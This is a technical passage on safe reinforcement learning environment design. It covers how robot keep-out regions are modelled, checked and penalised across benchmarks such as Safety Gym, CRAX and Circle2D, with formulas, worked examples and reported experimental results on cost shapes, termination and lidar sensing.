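Representing a long robot as a single circle rules out corridors that it could drive through lengthwise. For example, a robot 0.4 m long and 0.2 m wide needs a circle about 0.45 m in diameter. Covering the body with several smaller circles mostly fixes this. Braking distance is harder to account for because it depends on speed. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, but a fixed margin of that size is larger than necessary when the robot is moving slowly.

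Some simulators have a built-in margin. *Benchmark Pushing Environment*, the documentation of a simulator with movers that travel over tiles, describes one offset that enlarges a mover's collision shape and another that in effect shifts the walls inwards. Both default to zero. Enlarging every mover by 5 cm keeps two movers 10 cm apart, so it is easy to make the gap twice as large as intended.

Hazards in Safety-Gymnasium have no such allowance. The suite measures the distance from the agent's position to the hazard's center and compares it with the hazard's radius. A round robot can therefore have nearly half of its body over the hazard while the cost signal stays at zero. That may be fine for a benchmark, but a designer who wants to keep the whole body off the hazard has to add the robot's radius to the hazard's.

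### What stands in the region

Safety-Gymnasium sorts its objects into three classes. A Geom stays in place even when something hits it, a FreeGeom moves when something pushes it, and a Mocap moves by itself in a set pattern. The class does not determine whether the agent can pass through an object or whether contact incurs a cost.

| Object | Class | Solid? | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
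| Hazard | Geom | No | Being inside |
| Pillar | Geom | Yes | Contact |
| Wrong button | Geom | Yes | Contact |
| Boundary wall ("sigwall") | Geom | No | Crossing outwards |
| Fixed wall | Geom | Yes | Contact |
| Vase | FreeGeom | Yes | Contact or movement |
| Gremlin | Mocap | Yes | Contact |

The agent has the most freedom with hazards, because it can drive into one, stop there and leave. Safety Gym's main source file, *engine.py*, builds hazards and goal areas in almost the same way, as see-through cylinders with a default radius of 0.3 m and collisions switched off. The agent therefore collects experience both inside and outside a hazard, and learns how much time it saves by cutting through.

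The agent can never enter a pillar, however large its cost budget, so it learns nothing about the inside and the cost can only discourage touching the surface. Some solid objects carry no cost. Ray and colleagues note that the first constrained level of the Push task contains a pillar the robot can hit without penalty, and Safety Gym's plain walls have no constraint. A solid object without a cost is harmless if it represents a real wall. If it represents the edge of a loading dock, the agent may learn to lean on it and slide along to the goal, and the same policy would drive a real robot off the edge. A passable region with a cost better models anything that won't physically stop the robot.

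The agent can change the layout by moving vases. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page lists separate costs for touching a vase, displacing it and setting it in motion, but level 2 of the Goal task, which has ten vases, enables only the contact and speed costs. A vase's new position therefore incurs no cost once the vase has come to rest, so an agent with some cost budget left can push a vase aside and use the cleared lane for the rest of the episode. Movable objects also make the check noisier. The simulated vases sink very slightly into the floor, by an amount that varies over time, so Safety Gym ignores displacements below 1 mm and speeds below 0.1 mm/s.

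A gremlin's forbidden region moves over time. With the default settings, the gremlin is a cube 0.2 m wide that circles at a radius of 0.3 m, so it stays within a disc of radius 0.44 m. An agent can avoid the whole disc without predicting the gremlin's motion, but the disc covers about 15 times the area that the gremlin occupies at any moment. To use the rest of the disc, the agent has to learn where the gremlin will be next.

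The same button is sometimes the goal and sometimes forbidden. The robot has to press whichever of four buttons the simulator has selected, and touching any other incurs a cost. An agent that learned to seek all buttons or avoid all buttons would fail. For ten steps after each success (the default), the agent cannot observe the buttons and can touch any of them without incurring a cost.

In the Circle task, boundary walls mark the edge of the region that the robot must stay inside, but the robot can drive through them. The target circle extends beyond these walls, and Ji and colleagues describe the best permitted path as following straight segments where the circle would leave the safe area. A well-trained agent therefore spends much of its time right beside the boundary, where an error of a few centimeters can make it violate the constraint.

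### Where the check and the drawing come apart

A region can look right on screen but fail to produce costs where the designer expects them. The `keepout` parameter only spaces objects apart, but it is easy to mistake for the radius of a keep-out zone. To generate a layout, the simulator picks a random position for each object and accepts it if the distance to every object already placed is at least the sum of the two objects' keepouts, plus an optional margin. After 100 failed tries for one object, it restarts the layout, and after 10,000 failed layouts, it reports an error. During an episode, it repeats this distance test only when it places a new goal.

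By default, hazards have a radius (`size`) of 0.3 m and a keepout of 0.4 m. Raising the keepout to 0.6 m makes the task easier, because hazard centers are then at least 1.2 m apart instead of 0.8 m, while the agent is still penalized only within 0.3 m of a center. To make the agent stay further away, a designer has to increase `size`, which enlarges the penalized region. The two settings have to be chosen together because they determine the minimum gap between hazards. At the defaults, this gap is 0.2 m, exactly enough for a robot 0.2 m wide. With a 5 cm margin on each side, the robot needs 0.3 m and can't fit through the gap.

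Another problem is that the simulator checks only certain bodies. In CRAX's Push task, the agent pushes a block to a goal, but only the agent's contact with a hazard incurs a cost. The block passes through hazards freely. If the hazard is a pool of acid and the block is someone's luggage, an agent can satisfy the constraint while ruining the luggage. Similarly, in the Pathway task, a walking robot incurs a cost for where it puts its feet, but not for what the rest of its body passes over. Both choices are acceptable in a benchmark, but the designer should list every body that could do or suffer harm and confirm that the cost function covers each one.

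The check may still cover only part of a body on that list. CRAX's Reach task tests whether a robot arm overlaps a hazard by sampling points along its two links. Suppose the hazard has a radius of 5 cm and the points are 6 cm apart. If the hazard is centered between two points, the link can cut up to $5 - \sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 1$ cm into it without any point landing inside. Raising the radius in the check to $\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2}$, or about 5.8 cm, catches every such overlap but also flags some positions where the link doesn't touch the hazard.

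Time has gaps as well. Consider a robot that moves 0.2 m per step and crosses a forbidden strip 0.1 m wide. If the simulator tests only the robot's position at the end of each step, the chance that a crossing is detected is

$$\min\Big(1, \frac{\text{strip width}}{\text{distance per step}}\Big) = \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 50\%,$$

assuming that the robot's starting point is random relative to the strip. How much this matters depends on the limit. Each crossing has an average cost of 0.5, which is correct for a robot that spends half a step's worth of time in the strip, so an expected budget works as intended. A chance constraint on any entry would miss half of the violations.

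In CRAX, an unconstrained four-legged "ant" reaches 2.62 m/s and acts every 0.05 s, so it covers 13 cm per step. If the simulator tested one point on its body at each step, it would miss about a quarter of the crossings of a 10 cm strip. Missed crossings are less of a problem for solid objects because the physics engine works in finer steps, ten per agent step in Safety Gym by default. A pillar still blocks the robot, although a brief touch can begin and end between two cost reports.

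The designer can run the cost check at every physics step, which in the strip example means every 2 cm. It is also possible to test the whole line from the old position $p$ to the new position $q$. For a circular region, the closest point on that line to the center $c$ is $p + t(q - p)$, where

$$t = \min\Big\{1,\, \max\Big\{0,\, \frac{(c - p)\cdot(q - p)}{\|q - p\|^2}\Big\}\Big\},$$

and the robot has entered the region if that point is within $r$ of $c$. This works as long as the robot moves in a nearly straight line during one step. Widening the strip to 0.2 m in the check also catches every crossing, but the agent then pays for some positions that are actually allowed.

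### The same region, solid and passable

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduces Circle2D, a small environment that comes close to isolating the effect of solidity on what an agent learns. The agent starts to the right of a large circular region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the circle's center. The center is off limits, but a corridor cut into the left side leads to the best permitted position. A safe agent has to travel around the circle to get there, for a return of between −11 and −12. Episodes last at most 50 steps.

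At level 0 the region is solid. If the agent tries to enter, the simulator undoes the move and adds a cost of 1. At level 1 the region has the same shape, but the agent can enter it and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside. Levels 2 and 3 are also passable and have extra notches in the circle, which act as dead ends with fairly good reward.

Eckel and colleagues trained five methods for a million steps each, with three random seeds and a cost limit of 5. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag both use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost penalty that rises while the agent is over the limit, but SAC-Lag also reuses stored experience. CPO tries to keep each policy update within the limit. SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a barrier function, a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. WCSAC applies the limit to the worst half of outcomes instead of the average.

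| Method | Return, solid | Cost, solid | Return, passable | Cost, passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | −21.3 | 11.6 | −4.7 | 9.4 |
| CPO | −21.7 | 19.6 | −25.3 | 7.0 |
| SAC-Lag | −14.5 | 0 | −13.7 | 3.3 |
| SAC-LB | −15.8 | 0 | −15.6 | 0.5 |
| WCSAC | −19.0 | 1.7 | −18.1 | 0.3 |

(The table reads TRPO-Lag's reported 4.68 at level 1 as −4.68, in line with its returns of −4.2 and −4.4 at levels 2 and 3.)

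TRPO-Lag went straight through the region at all three passable levels, earning a far better return than any safe route could, at nearly twice the permitted cost. A cost of about 9 in a 50-step episode suggests that the agent crossed in about nine steps and then waited somewhere that incurred no cost, probably at the inner end of the corridor. Making the region solid blocked this route but did not lead TRPO-Lag to find the corridor. Both TRPO-Lag and CPO kept pushing against the circle, which is why they were further over the limit when the region was solid.

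SAC-LB had nearly the same return whether the region was solid or passable, and it was the only method to settle in the corridor at level 1 without exceeding the limit. WCSAC stayed safe in the passable version by settling in a poor position outside the corridor.

Circle2D gives a cost for contact even when the region is solid, so it does not test a plain wall with no cost signal. Other suites offer less controlled comparisons. CRAX's Goal task has 12 passable hazards at level 1 and 8 passable plus 8 solid ones at level 2, so the number of obstacles changes along with their solidity. MiniGrid, a suite of small gridworlds, has a crossing task in which the designer can build the same barriers out of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so this compares a wall with termination. The agent cannot walk through the lava to collect the reward on the other side, whereas TRPO-Lag learned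 to cross the region in Circle2D and collect the reward.

Three seeds are enough to support the finding about TRPO-Lag but not to rank the other methods. If driving through varied by chance between runs, seeing it in three out of three runs would show, at 95% confidence, only that it happens at least 37% of the time. However, the pattern held at three levels, and nine out of nine runs raises that figure to 72% if we treat the levels as alike. Small differences, such as SAC-LB's 0.2 points of return between the two versions, mean very little. On CRAX's tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first few runs gave similar results by chance.

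An average cost within the limit can hide individual runs that exceed it. SAC-Lag's average cost at level 1 was 3.3, within the limit of 5, but one run that drove through the region at a cost of 10 and two runs with no cost would give the same average. Eckel and colleagues report a similar split at level 2, where some SAC-Lag and WCSAC runs ignored the region while others stopped in a dead end at zero cost.

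## Choosing the signal the agent gets on entry

If the agent can cross a region's boundary, the designer must decide how the environment responds. It can end the episode or return a cost, which may be constant inside the region, increase with depth, or start before the boundary. The choice affects which routes fit a given cost budget and how much the agent learns from each mistake.

### Four shapes of cost

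Take a round hazard with a radius $r$ of 0.3 m, and let $d$ be the robot's distance from the hazard's center. The indicator cost is 1 whenever $d \le r$. For the round, passable hazards in CRAX's Goal and Push tasks, Tomilin and colleagues use a depth cost instead:

$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{r}\Big).$$

The benchmark multiplies this by a weight, which is 1 in these examples. At 24 cm from the center, or 6 cm inside the edge, the depth cost is 0.2 and the indicator cost is 1. The two costs are equal only at the center. CRAX's Pathway task squares the depth, which lowers the cost at the same position to 0.04.

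Inside the region, the indicator cost stays constant until the robot leaves, while the depth cost falls as the robot moves toward the edge. A depth cost suits heat or radiation, which get worse toward the source. An indicator cost is better for a property line, where even a centimeter of entry counts as trespass.

An approach cost depends on movement instead of position. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested the version

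$$c_t = \max(0,\; d_{t-1} - d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$. This warns the agent long before it reaches the edge, but it has odd consequences. A robot that passes a hazard safely still pays for having come closer, and one that parks in the middle of a hazard pays nothing for staying there.

An exponential penalty depends on position again, but extends past the edge. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, train an agent to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope at a bright object such as the Sun. The keep-out zone is a cone of directions. If $m$ is the angle in radians between the telescope's line of sight and the edge of the cone, the agent loses

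$$P = \begin{cases} \beta & m \le 0 \\ \beta e^{-\alpha m} & m > 0 \end{cases}$$

from its reward at every step. Yang and Ben-Larbi set $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 66$. A slower decay rate of 20 shows how much depends on $\alpha$:

| Angle outside the zone | Penalty, $\alpha = 66$ | Penalty, $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 10 |
| 1° | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2° | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 5° | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| 10° | 0.0001 | 0.3 |

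The penalty falls to 1% of its maximum 4° outside the zone with the faster decay and 13° outside with the slower one. A zone shaped as a cone with a half-angle of 25° covers 4.7% of the sky, but the penalty exceeds that 1% level over 6.3% of the sky with the faster decay and 10.7% with the slower one. The slower decay therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid more than twice the area of the zone itself.

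Even with this advance warning, the trained agent entered the zone in 2.66% of 10,000 simulated maneuvers. This may be partly because the penalty is too small. Once the telescope is on target, the agent receives a reward of up to 10 per step, which is also the most it can lose per step inside the zone. Crossing the zone therefore gives about the same total reward as a detour that delays arrival by as many steps as the agent would spend inside. Imperfect training could also explain some of the violations.

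### What one budget allows

Suppose a robot starts 1 m from the center of the hazard, which has a radius of 30 cm, and drives in a straight line at 2 cm per step. If it passes 35 cm from the center, it misses the hazard. If it passes 24 cm from the center, it spends 18 steps inside, and if it drives through the center, it spends 30 steps inside.

| Cost | Near miss | Graze | Central crossing | Grazes within a budget of 25 |
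|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 | 18 | 30 | 1 |
| Depth | 0 | 2.3 | 15 | 10 |
| Squared depth | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 67 |
| Approach (in meters) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 32 |

Rescaling the budget does not fix this, because moving from an indicator to a depth cost halves the cost of a central crossing but divides the cost of a graze by almost 8. With a depth cost, an agent with some budget has a strong incentive to clip the edges of hazards. The approach cost has the opposite problem, since a near miss incurs almost as much cost as a graze.

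Some tasks use both depth and indicator costs. At the hardest level of CRAX's Goal task, round passable hazards have a depth cost and square ones an indicator cost, and both count toward one budget. Cutting across the edge of a round hazard therefore adds much less cost than cutting across the edge of a square one, although nothing about the task suggests that it is less dangerous.

CRAX uses a budget of 25 for all eight tasks. At the easiest level, even an agent trained without any constraint ends up within that budget on two of them, Height and Pathway. Height's cost grows with the distance above the ceiling, and Pathway uses the squared depth cost. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the shape of the cost may not fully explain this, but a budget of 25 clearly does not require the same caution in every task. Setting the budget too strictly also affects reward more than setting it too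 loosely. When Tomilin and colleagues trained one constrained method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained.

An exponential cost never reaches zero, so no policy can meet a budget of zero. A telescope that stays 5° outside the zone for a 1,000-step episode accumulates a cost of about 32 with $\alpha = 66$ and about 1,750 with $\alpha = 20$. The nonzero cost is less of a problem when the exponential is a penalty in the reward, as in Yang and Ben-Larbi's design, because only differences between policies matter there.

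Some training methods require another conversion because they limit the discounted cost that the agent expects from its current state. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, multiply the episode budget by

$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

where $T$ is the episode length. With 400 steps and a discount factor of 0.975, an episode budget of 10 becomes a limit of 1. The formula amounts to spreading the budget evenly over the episode, which is a poor description of a robot that crosses one hazard and then drives on clear floor.

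The environment can log an indicator cost (1 for each step inside the region, 0 otherwise) alongside whatever signal the agent trains on. Designers can then compare the number of steps spent inside the region even after they change the shape of the training signal.

### Costs that start before the edge

Indicator and depth costs are both zero until the agent enters the unsafe region. He et al. suspected that this is why constrained methods keep violating constraints even with a cost budget of zero. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrange-multiplier method, in Safety Gym, and neither eliminated violations. Lowering the budget to −1 stopped violations under CPO but greatly reduced reward, and it made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

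With the approach cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but again earned less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. A zero budget helps explain CPO's result, because with the approach cost it forbids the robot from ever moving closer to its nearest hazard, which rules out most routes across a crowded floor. He and colleagues note that when CPO cannot meet its budget, its updates address only the constraint, so it probably stopped pursuing the goal. PPO-Lagrangian keeps optimizing reward minus a weighted cost, even when it exceeds the budget.

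Small changes to the formula gave worse results. He et al. also tried $d_{t-1} - d_t$ without the maximum, which makes the cost negative when the robot moves away, and neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian eliminated violations. He et al. attribute this to the negative costs. Over an episode, the terms cancel to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard at no net cost if it ends up far enough away. Another version assigned a cost of 1 to any step that brought the robot closer, however slightly. CPO then reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost most of their reward.

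He and colleagues therefore searched for a cost automatically. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that turned the robot's lidar readings for hazards into an extra cost, which they added to the original one. They started with 50 random candidates, trained both methods on each, kept the 10% with the fewest violations, and randomly altered their parameters to produce the next generation. The search took 54 hours on their machine, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run.

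They ran the best candidate with five random seeds per environment. With a simple point robot, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others, which replaced the hazards with pillars, the goal task with pushing a box, or both. The results were the same with a wheeled car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never learned to do the task. The extra cost also reduced reward, but much less than the hand-made safety margin that eliminated violations, which was three times the normal size.

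The paper attributes the original failure to indicator costs, but its appendix gives the hazard cost as $\max(0, R - d)$, where $R$ is the hazard's radius. If that formula is right, the methods that failed on hazards already had a cost that grows with depth, and it was the pillar tasks that used an indicator. The improvement would then come from the cost outside the hazard's edge. This is consistent with a map of the learned cost, which has positive values in a band around the hazard.

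The budget was still zero, but neither method brought the sum of the original and extra costs down to zero. The agents kept out of the hazards but went over budget by incurring the extra cost on safe ground. A designer who adds a warning band should therefore judge the result by the original cost.

### Costs that are rare

Li and colleagues found a related problem in methods that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. These methods train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. On five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with ten seeds each and a cost budget of 10, the critic's predictions were too low early in training. The agents exceeded the budget during that period, both while collecting data and in tests.

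This is to be expected when most stored steps have a cost of zero. Until the critic has trained on enough violations, it predicts little cost almost everywhere, and the agent then favors the actions whose cost the critic underestimates most. Li and colleagues designed their method to explore more carefully, but on these tasks it behaved much like a version without that feature. They concluded that the underestimated cost was the main bottleneck.

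A binary cost can still give frequent feedback. Li and colleagues also used a cost of 0 or 1 on tasks where a robot must stay below a speed limit, and the robot receives a cost of 1 at every step it runs too fast. Their method quickly brought test costs on these tasks close to zero. A small hazard on a large floor gives far less feedback under the same formula, so a designer should check how often the cost is nonzero in early training data. Li and colleagues suggest replaying informative experiences more often, which would leave the cost unchanged, but they did not test this.

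Li and colleagues tried denser costs in simulated driving, where the car has to turn and change lanes among other vehicles. One was based on time to collision, and another on a field of risk around the car. Both sped up learning at first, but the final policies were worse than those trained with a plain cost for each unsafe event. Li and colleagues suspect that the denser costs steered the agent toward avoiding particular kinds of danger and kept it from finding better solutions. They report these trials in a few sentences without figures, so the evidence is weaker than that from the AutoCost experiments, but both papers found that warning the agent before a violation has drawbacks.

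If events that end the episode have different costs, the agent can learn to trigger the one with the lowest cost to avoid the others. When Li and colleagues gave leaving the road a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid the collision. In their final design, every unsafe event has a cost of 10, and leaving the road and colliding both end the episode.

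### Ending the episode

The cliff-walking gridworld in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* is the classic example of a penalty with a reset. The grid is 12 cells wide and 4 high. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and a cliff fills the ten cells between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

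The reset alone keeps the best policy off the cliff, because a fall only wastes steps. If a fall ended the episode instead, the agent could escape the step penalties by jumping, as on the two-route grid, unless the penalty for falling were above 13.

The size of the penalty still matters while the agent is learning. Sutton and Barto's agents choose a random action on one step in ten, which gives a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each cell beside it. Over ten such cells, the chance of at least one fall is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. Q-learning, which values each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off during training. Sarsa accounts for the random actions, so it learns a longer route farther from the edge and earns more reward while training.

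*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns termination into a general method for constrained problems. It adds one extra state to the constrained Markov decision process. When an episode's total cost exceeds the budget, the agent moves to that state, receives a final reward $r_e$, and the episode ends. For deterministic environments with a fixed episode length, the paper proves that the best policy in the new problem is also the best in the constrained one if $r_e$ is low enough. An ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the new problem.

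In one of the mazes used by Sun and colleagues, an agent has 32 steps to cross a 16-by-16 area without touching lava. Each step before the goal gives −0.1, so an agent that wanders for the whole episode gets a return of −3.2. They set $r_e$ to −10, which is low enough that touching lava is always worse than being lost. If $r_e$ were −1, a lost agent would do better to step into the lava immediately. In the navigation tasks, lower values of $r_e$ made agents more cautious, which reduced both cost and reward.

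Ending the episode at the first entry also changes what a budget means. An indicator cost can then total at most 1 per episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of entering the region. A budget of 0.01 allows entry in up to 1% of episodes, and a budget of 25 has no effect.

The method should save training data, since the agent never has to learn what to do in forbidden states. For a deterministic world with a finite number of states, where forbidden states cannot be left, Sun and colleagues show that the worst-case reward lost during learning can fall by a factor of at least

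$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of forbidden ones. If 400 out of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 1.7. Episodes that end early save further steps.

In the easy maze, Sun and colleagues' agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs, while CPO succeeded in 4 and a Lagrangian method in 3. In the hard maze, the figures were 8, 0 and 1. These results overstate the benefit of early termination alone, because the agent also had a recurrent network that summarized its recent steps. Sun and colleagues added the network because, when every mistake ends the episode, the agent sees only a small area around its starting point and has to generalize from there.

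### Reducing future reward in proportion to the violation

Termination doesn't have to be all or nothing. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", give each violation a probability of ending the agent's future reward. If $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, the probability at each step is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\, \text{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\Big).$$

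The clip function limits the ratio to values between 0 and 1. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation in recent training data, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability the designer allows. The learning algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by $1 - \delta$, which has the same expected effect as random termination. The simulator does not reset the robot, so the agent still experiences what happens next.

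For a hazard, the violation can be the depth of entry. If the robot is 6 cm inside, the scale is 15 cm and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 6/15 = 0.1$. After five such steps, $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of later reward remains. Going deeper raises $\delta$, so the agent has a reason to turn back even after entering.

Chane-Sane and colleagues raise $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for constraints that the robot may break while learning. At the starting value, the same five steps would leave 90% of later reward. Constraints that the robot should never break, such as hitting its knees on the ground, have a $p^{\max}$ of 1 throughout.

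Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torque. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four seeds, the method earned a total reward of 683 and broke a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A method that penalizes cost above a budget earned 593 and broke a limit 8% of the time. Ending all future reward at any violation, as Sun and colleagues did, earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback. Keeping the graded formula but setting every $p^{\max}$ to 1 failed in the same way.

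The method has no budget, and the penalty for a violation depends on how much reward the agent still expects. Over five steps with $\delta = 0.1$, an agent loses 41 units if it expects to earn another 100, but only 4.1 if it expects another 10. The method therefore protects a region poorly wherever the agent expects little further reward, for instance at the end of an episode or in a layout with a distant goal.

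### Two faults and their corrections

Scaling down future rewards discourages violations only if the agent expects their total to be positive. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards for this reason. If an agent expects a total of −20 from now on, five steps with $\delta = 0.1$ raise that total to about −12, so the agent benefits from violating the constraint. Adding a large enough constant to every reward prevents this.

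*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (October 2026) describes the subtler fault mentioned earlier, in which a violation also shrinks the penalties for rough movement. Suppose smooth movement has a penalty of 0 and rough movement a penalty of 0.8. If the rough movement also causes a violation with $\delta = 0.5$, the agent loses only 0.4. Under a hard constraint, with $\delta = 1$, it loses nothing, the same as for smooth movement.

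With the paper's bounded, non-negative rewards, smooth movement might instead earn 0.8 and rough movement 0.2. A violation with $\delta = 0.5$ cuts the reward for rough movement to 0.1, and one with $\delta = 1$ cuts it to 0. The gap between the two rewards now widens as the violation grows, from 0.6 to 0.7 and then 0.8. The paper applies this rule to power use, smoothness and stability.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) identifies a separate problem with the scale $c_i^{\max}$ in a task with several phases. Because the scale follows the largest violation anywhere in the task, a constraint can become almost inactive in the phase that needs the most precision. For example, a robot might sometimes stray 1 m past a boundary on open floor but have to stay within 2 cm of its line in a docking bay. With $p^{\max} = 0.25$ and a scale of 1 m, a 2 cm error in the bay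 gives a termination probability of only 0.5%. If the bay had its own scale of 4 cm, the same error would give 12.5%.

The remedy, similar to giving the bay its own scale, is to split the constraint into a loose version that always applies and a tight one that applies only in the precise phase. In the paper's spacecraft task, the tight version applies during contact with the object the craft is catching. The paper reports that a single constraint failed there, as predicted. A map with both large open hazards and narrow passages could need the same split, even if the robot's task has no distinct phases.

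### When to let the agent continue

Ending the episode at a violation speeds up learning when what happens afterward is irrelevant to the task. Sun and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward, then trained three simulated walking robots with and without ending the episode at a fall. The robots learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. Without termination, an untrained robot can spend most of its time on the ground, so most of its data come from lying there.

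Li and colleagues saw the same thing in driving. When they let episodes continue after unsafe events, a car that left the road could stay off it until time ran out. The stored experience filled up with these stretches early in training, which severely slowed learning.

Continuing the episode makes the most sense when a real machine could enter the region and would have to get out again. A delivery robot that slides into a puddle still has to drive out, but an agent whose training episodes always ended at the water's edge has never practiced this. Its actions inside the puddle depend on how its network generalizes to unfamiliar observations. A depth cost or a graded loss of future reward lets the agent practice getting out, and a cap on the number of steps inside would keep this experience from dominating the data.

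Termination can also keep the agent from learning how to reach the goal. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a closed ring of forbidden cells, with a budget that allows one crossing. If the first violation ends the episode, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring, where the best permitted policy has to go. Even so, Sun and colleagues found that ending episodes at the first violation worked well in ordinary benchmarks. In a navigation task with a car, it led to lower cost and higher reward than tracking the remaining budget.

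Varying where episodes start helps with the narrower problem of an agent seeing too little of the map. When Sun and colleagues always started a maze agent at the center, it learned much better with the recurrent network than without it. They attribute this to the limited area the agent could see from a fixed start. A designer can widen that area by drawing starting positions from the whole floor. If the agent needs to learn how to leave the region, some episodes can start inside it, provided they do not end immediately.

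## Letting the agent perceive the region

Most cost signals arrive only once the agent is inside a region. To stay out of a region it has never entered, the agent also needs an observation that shows where the region is.

Suppose two gates lead to a goal, and in each episode one of them, picked at random, contains a hazard with a cost of 1. An agent that can see the hazard takes the other gate and incurs no cost. An agent that can't see it has an expected cost of 0.5 whichever gate it picks, and more training can't change that. With a budget of 0.1, it can cross in only one episode out of five. If the hazard is always in the left gate, the blind agent learns to go right and looks safe. If someone then moves the hazard to the right gate, the agent drives through the hazard every time.

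On an open floor, being unable to sense hazards mostly makes the agent cautious. Eight hazards with a radius of 0.3 m cover about 14% of a 4 m by 4 m floor. If their positions change every episode, the agent will be on a hazard for roughly 14% of the time it spends away from its starting point, which the simulator keeps free of hazards. If it is allowed 25 steps on hazards per episode, it can spend only about 180 of its 1,000 steps away from the start.

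### States that look the same

An ordinary constrained Markov decision process lets the policy depend on the full state. In HASARD, the Doom-based suite, Tomilin and colleagues use a partially observable version, which adds a set of observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. When several states produce the same observation, a policy without memory has to treat them alike. The cost it should expect from an action is then an average over all of them:

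$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid o, a] = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, c(s, a).$$

In the gate example, the blind agent cannot tell the two layouts apart, so each has a probability of one half. A useful sensor produces a different observation for each layout.

If the environment includes the last step's cost in the observation, an agent with memory can back out of a hazard after one step and remember where the hazard was. But it still has to enter each hazard once to find it.

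Designers can easily make the mistake of assigning a cost to hazards the agent can't sense. In Safety Gym, *engine.py* has separate switches for assigning the cost (`constrain_hazards`) and for letting the agent sense hazards (`observe_hazards`). Both are off by default, so turning on only the first causes this problem. With Safety-Gymnasium's template for new objects, the agent's lidar detects the object by default, but contact has no cost until the designer adds one.

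### Simulated lidar, step by step

The default lidar in both suites doesn't trace any light. The program loops over the objects and computes what to report, a method known as pseudo-lidar. With the default settings on Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* page, it divides the circle around the robot into 16 bins of 22.5° each and detects objects up to 3 m away. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe training methods, includes its own version of the calculation. For each hazard, the program does the following:

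1. It finds the distance $D$ and the angle $\theta$ from the robot to the hazard's center, in a frame that turns with the robot.
2. It computes a reading $s = \max(0,\, 3 - D)/3$.
3. It writes $s$ into the bin that contains $\theta$, unless the bin already holds a larger number.
4. It spills part of the reading into the two neighboring bins. If the hazard lies a fraction $f$ of the way across its bin, the next bin gets $fs$ and the previous one gets $(1-f)s$, again only if these are larger than what is there.

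For example, a hazard 1.2 m away at an angle of 30° gives a reading of $(3 - 1.2)/3 = 0.6$. It lies a third of the way across bin 1, which runs from 22.5° to 45°, so bin 1 reads 0.6, bin 2 reads 0.2 and bin 0 reads 0.4. The readings in the neighbouring bins let the agent work out the direction more finely than 22.5°, because $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ is the hazard's fractional position across bin 1.

A second hazard 2.1 m away at 40° would give a reading of 0.3 on its own, but it shares bin 1 with the nearer hazard, which keeps the bin at 0.6. Adding the second hazard only raises bin 2 from 0.2 to 0.23. With ten hazards in random directions, each has a 44% chance of sharing its bin with another. Losing the farther hazard's reading usually does no harm, since the agent will detect that hazard after passing the nearer one.

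The range limits how fast the agent can safely drive. A hazard with a radius of 0.3 m first registers when its edge is 2.7 m away. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 3.3 m/s.

### A formula that runs backwards

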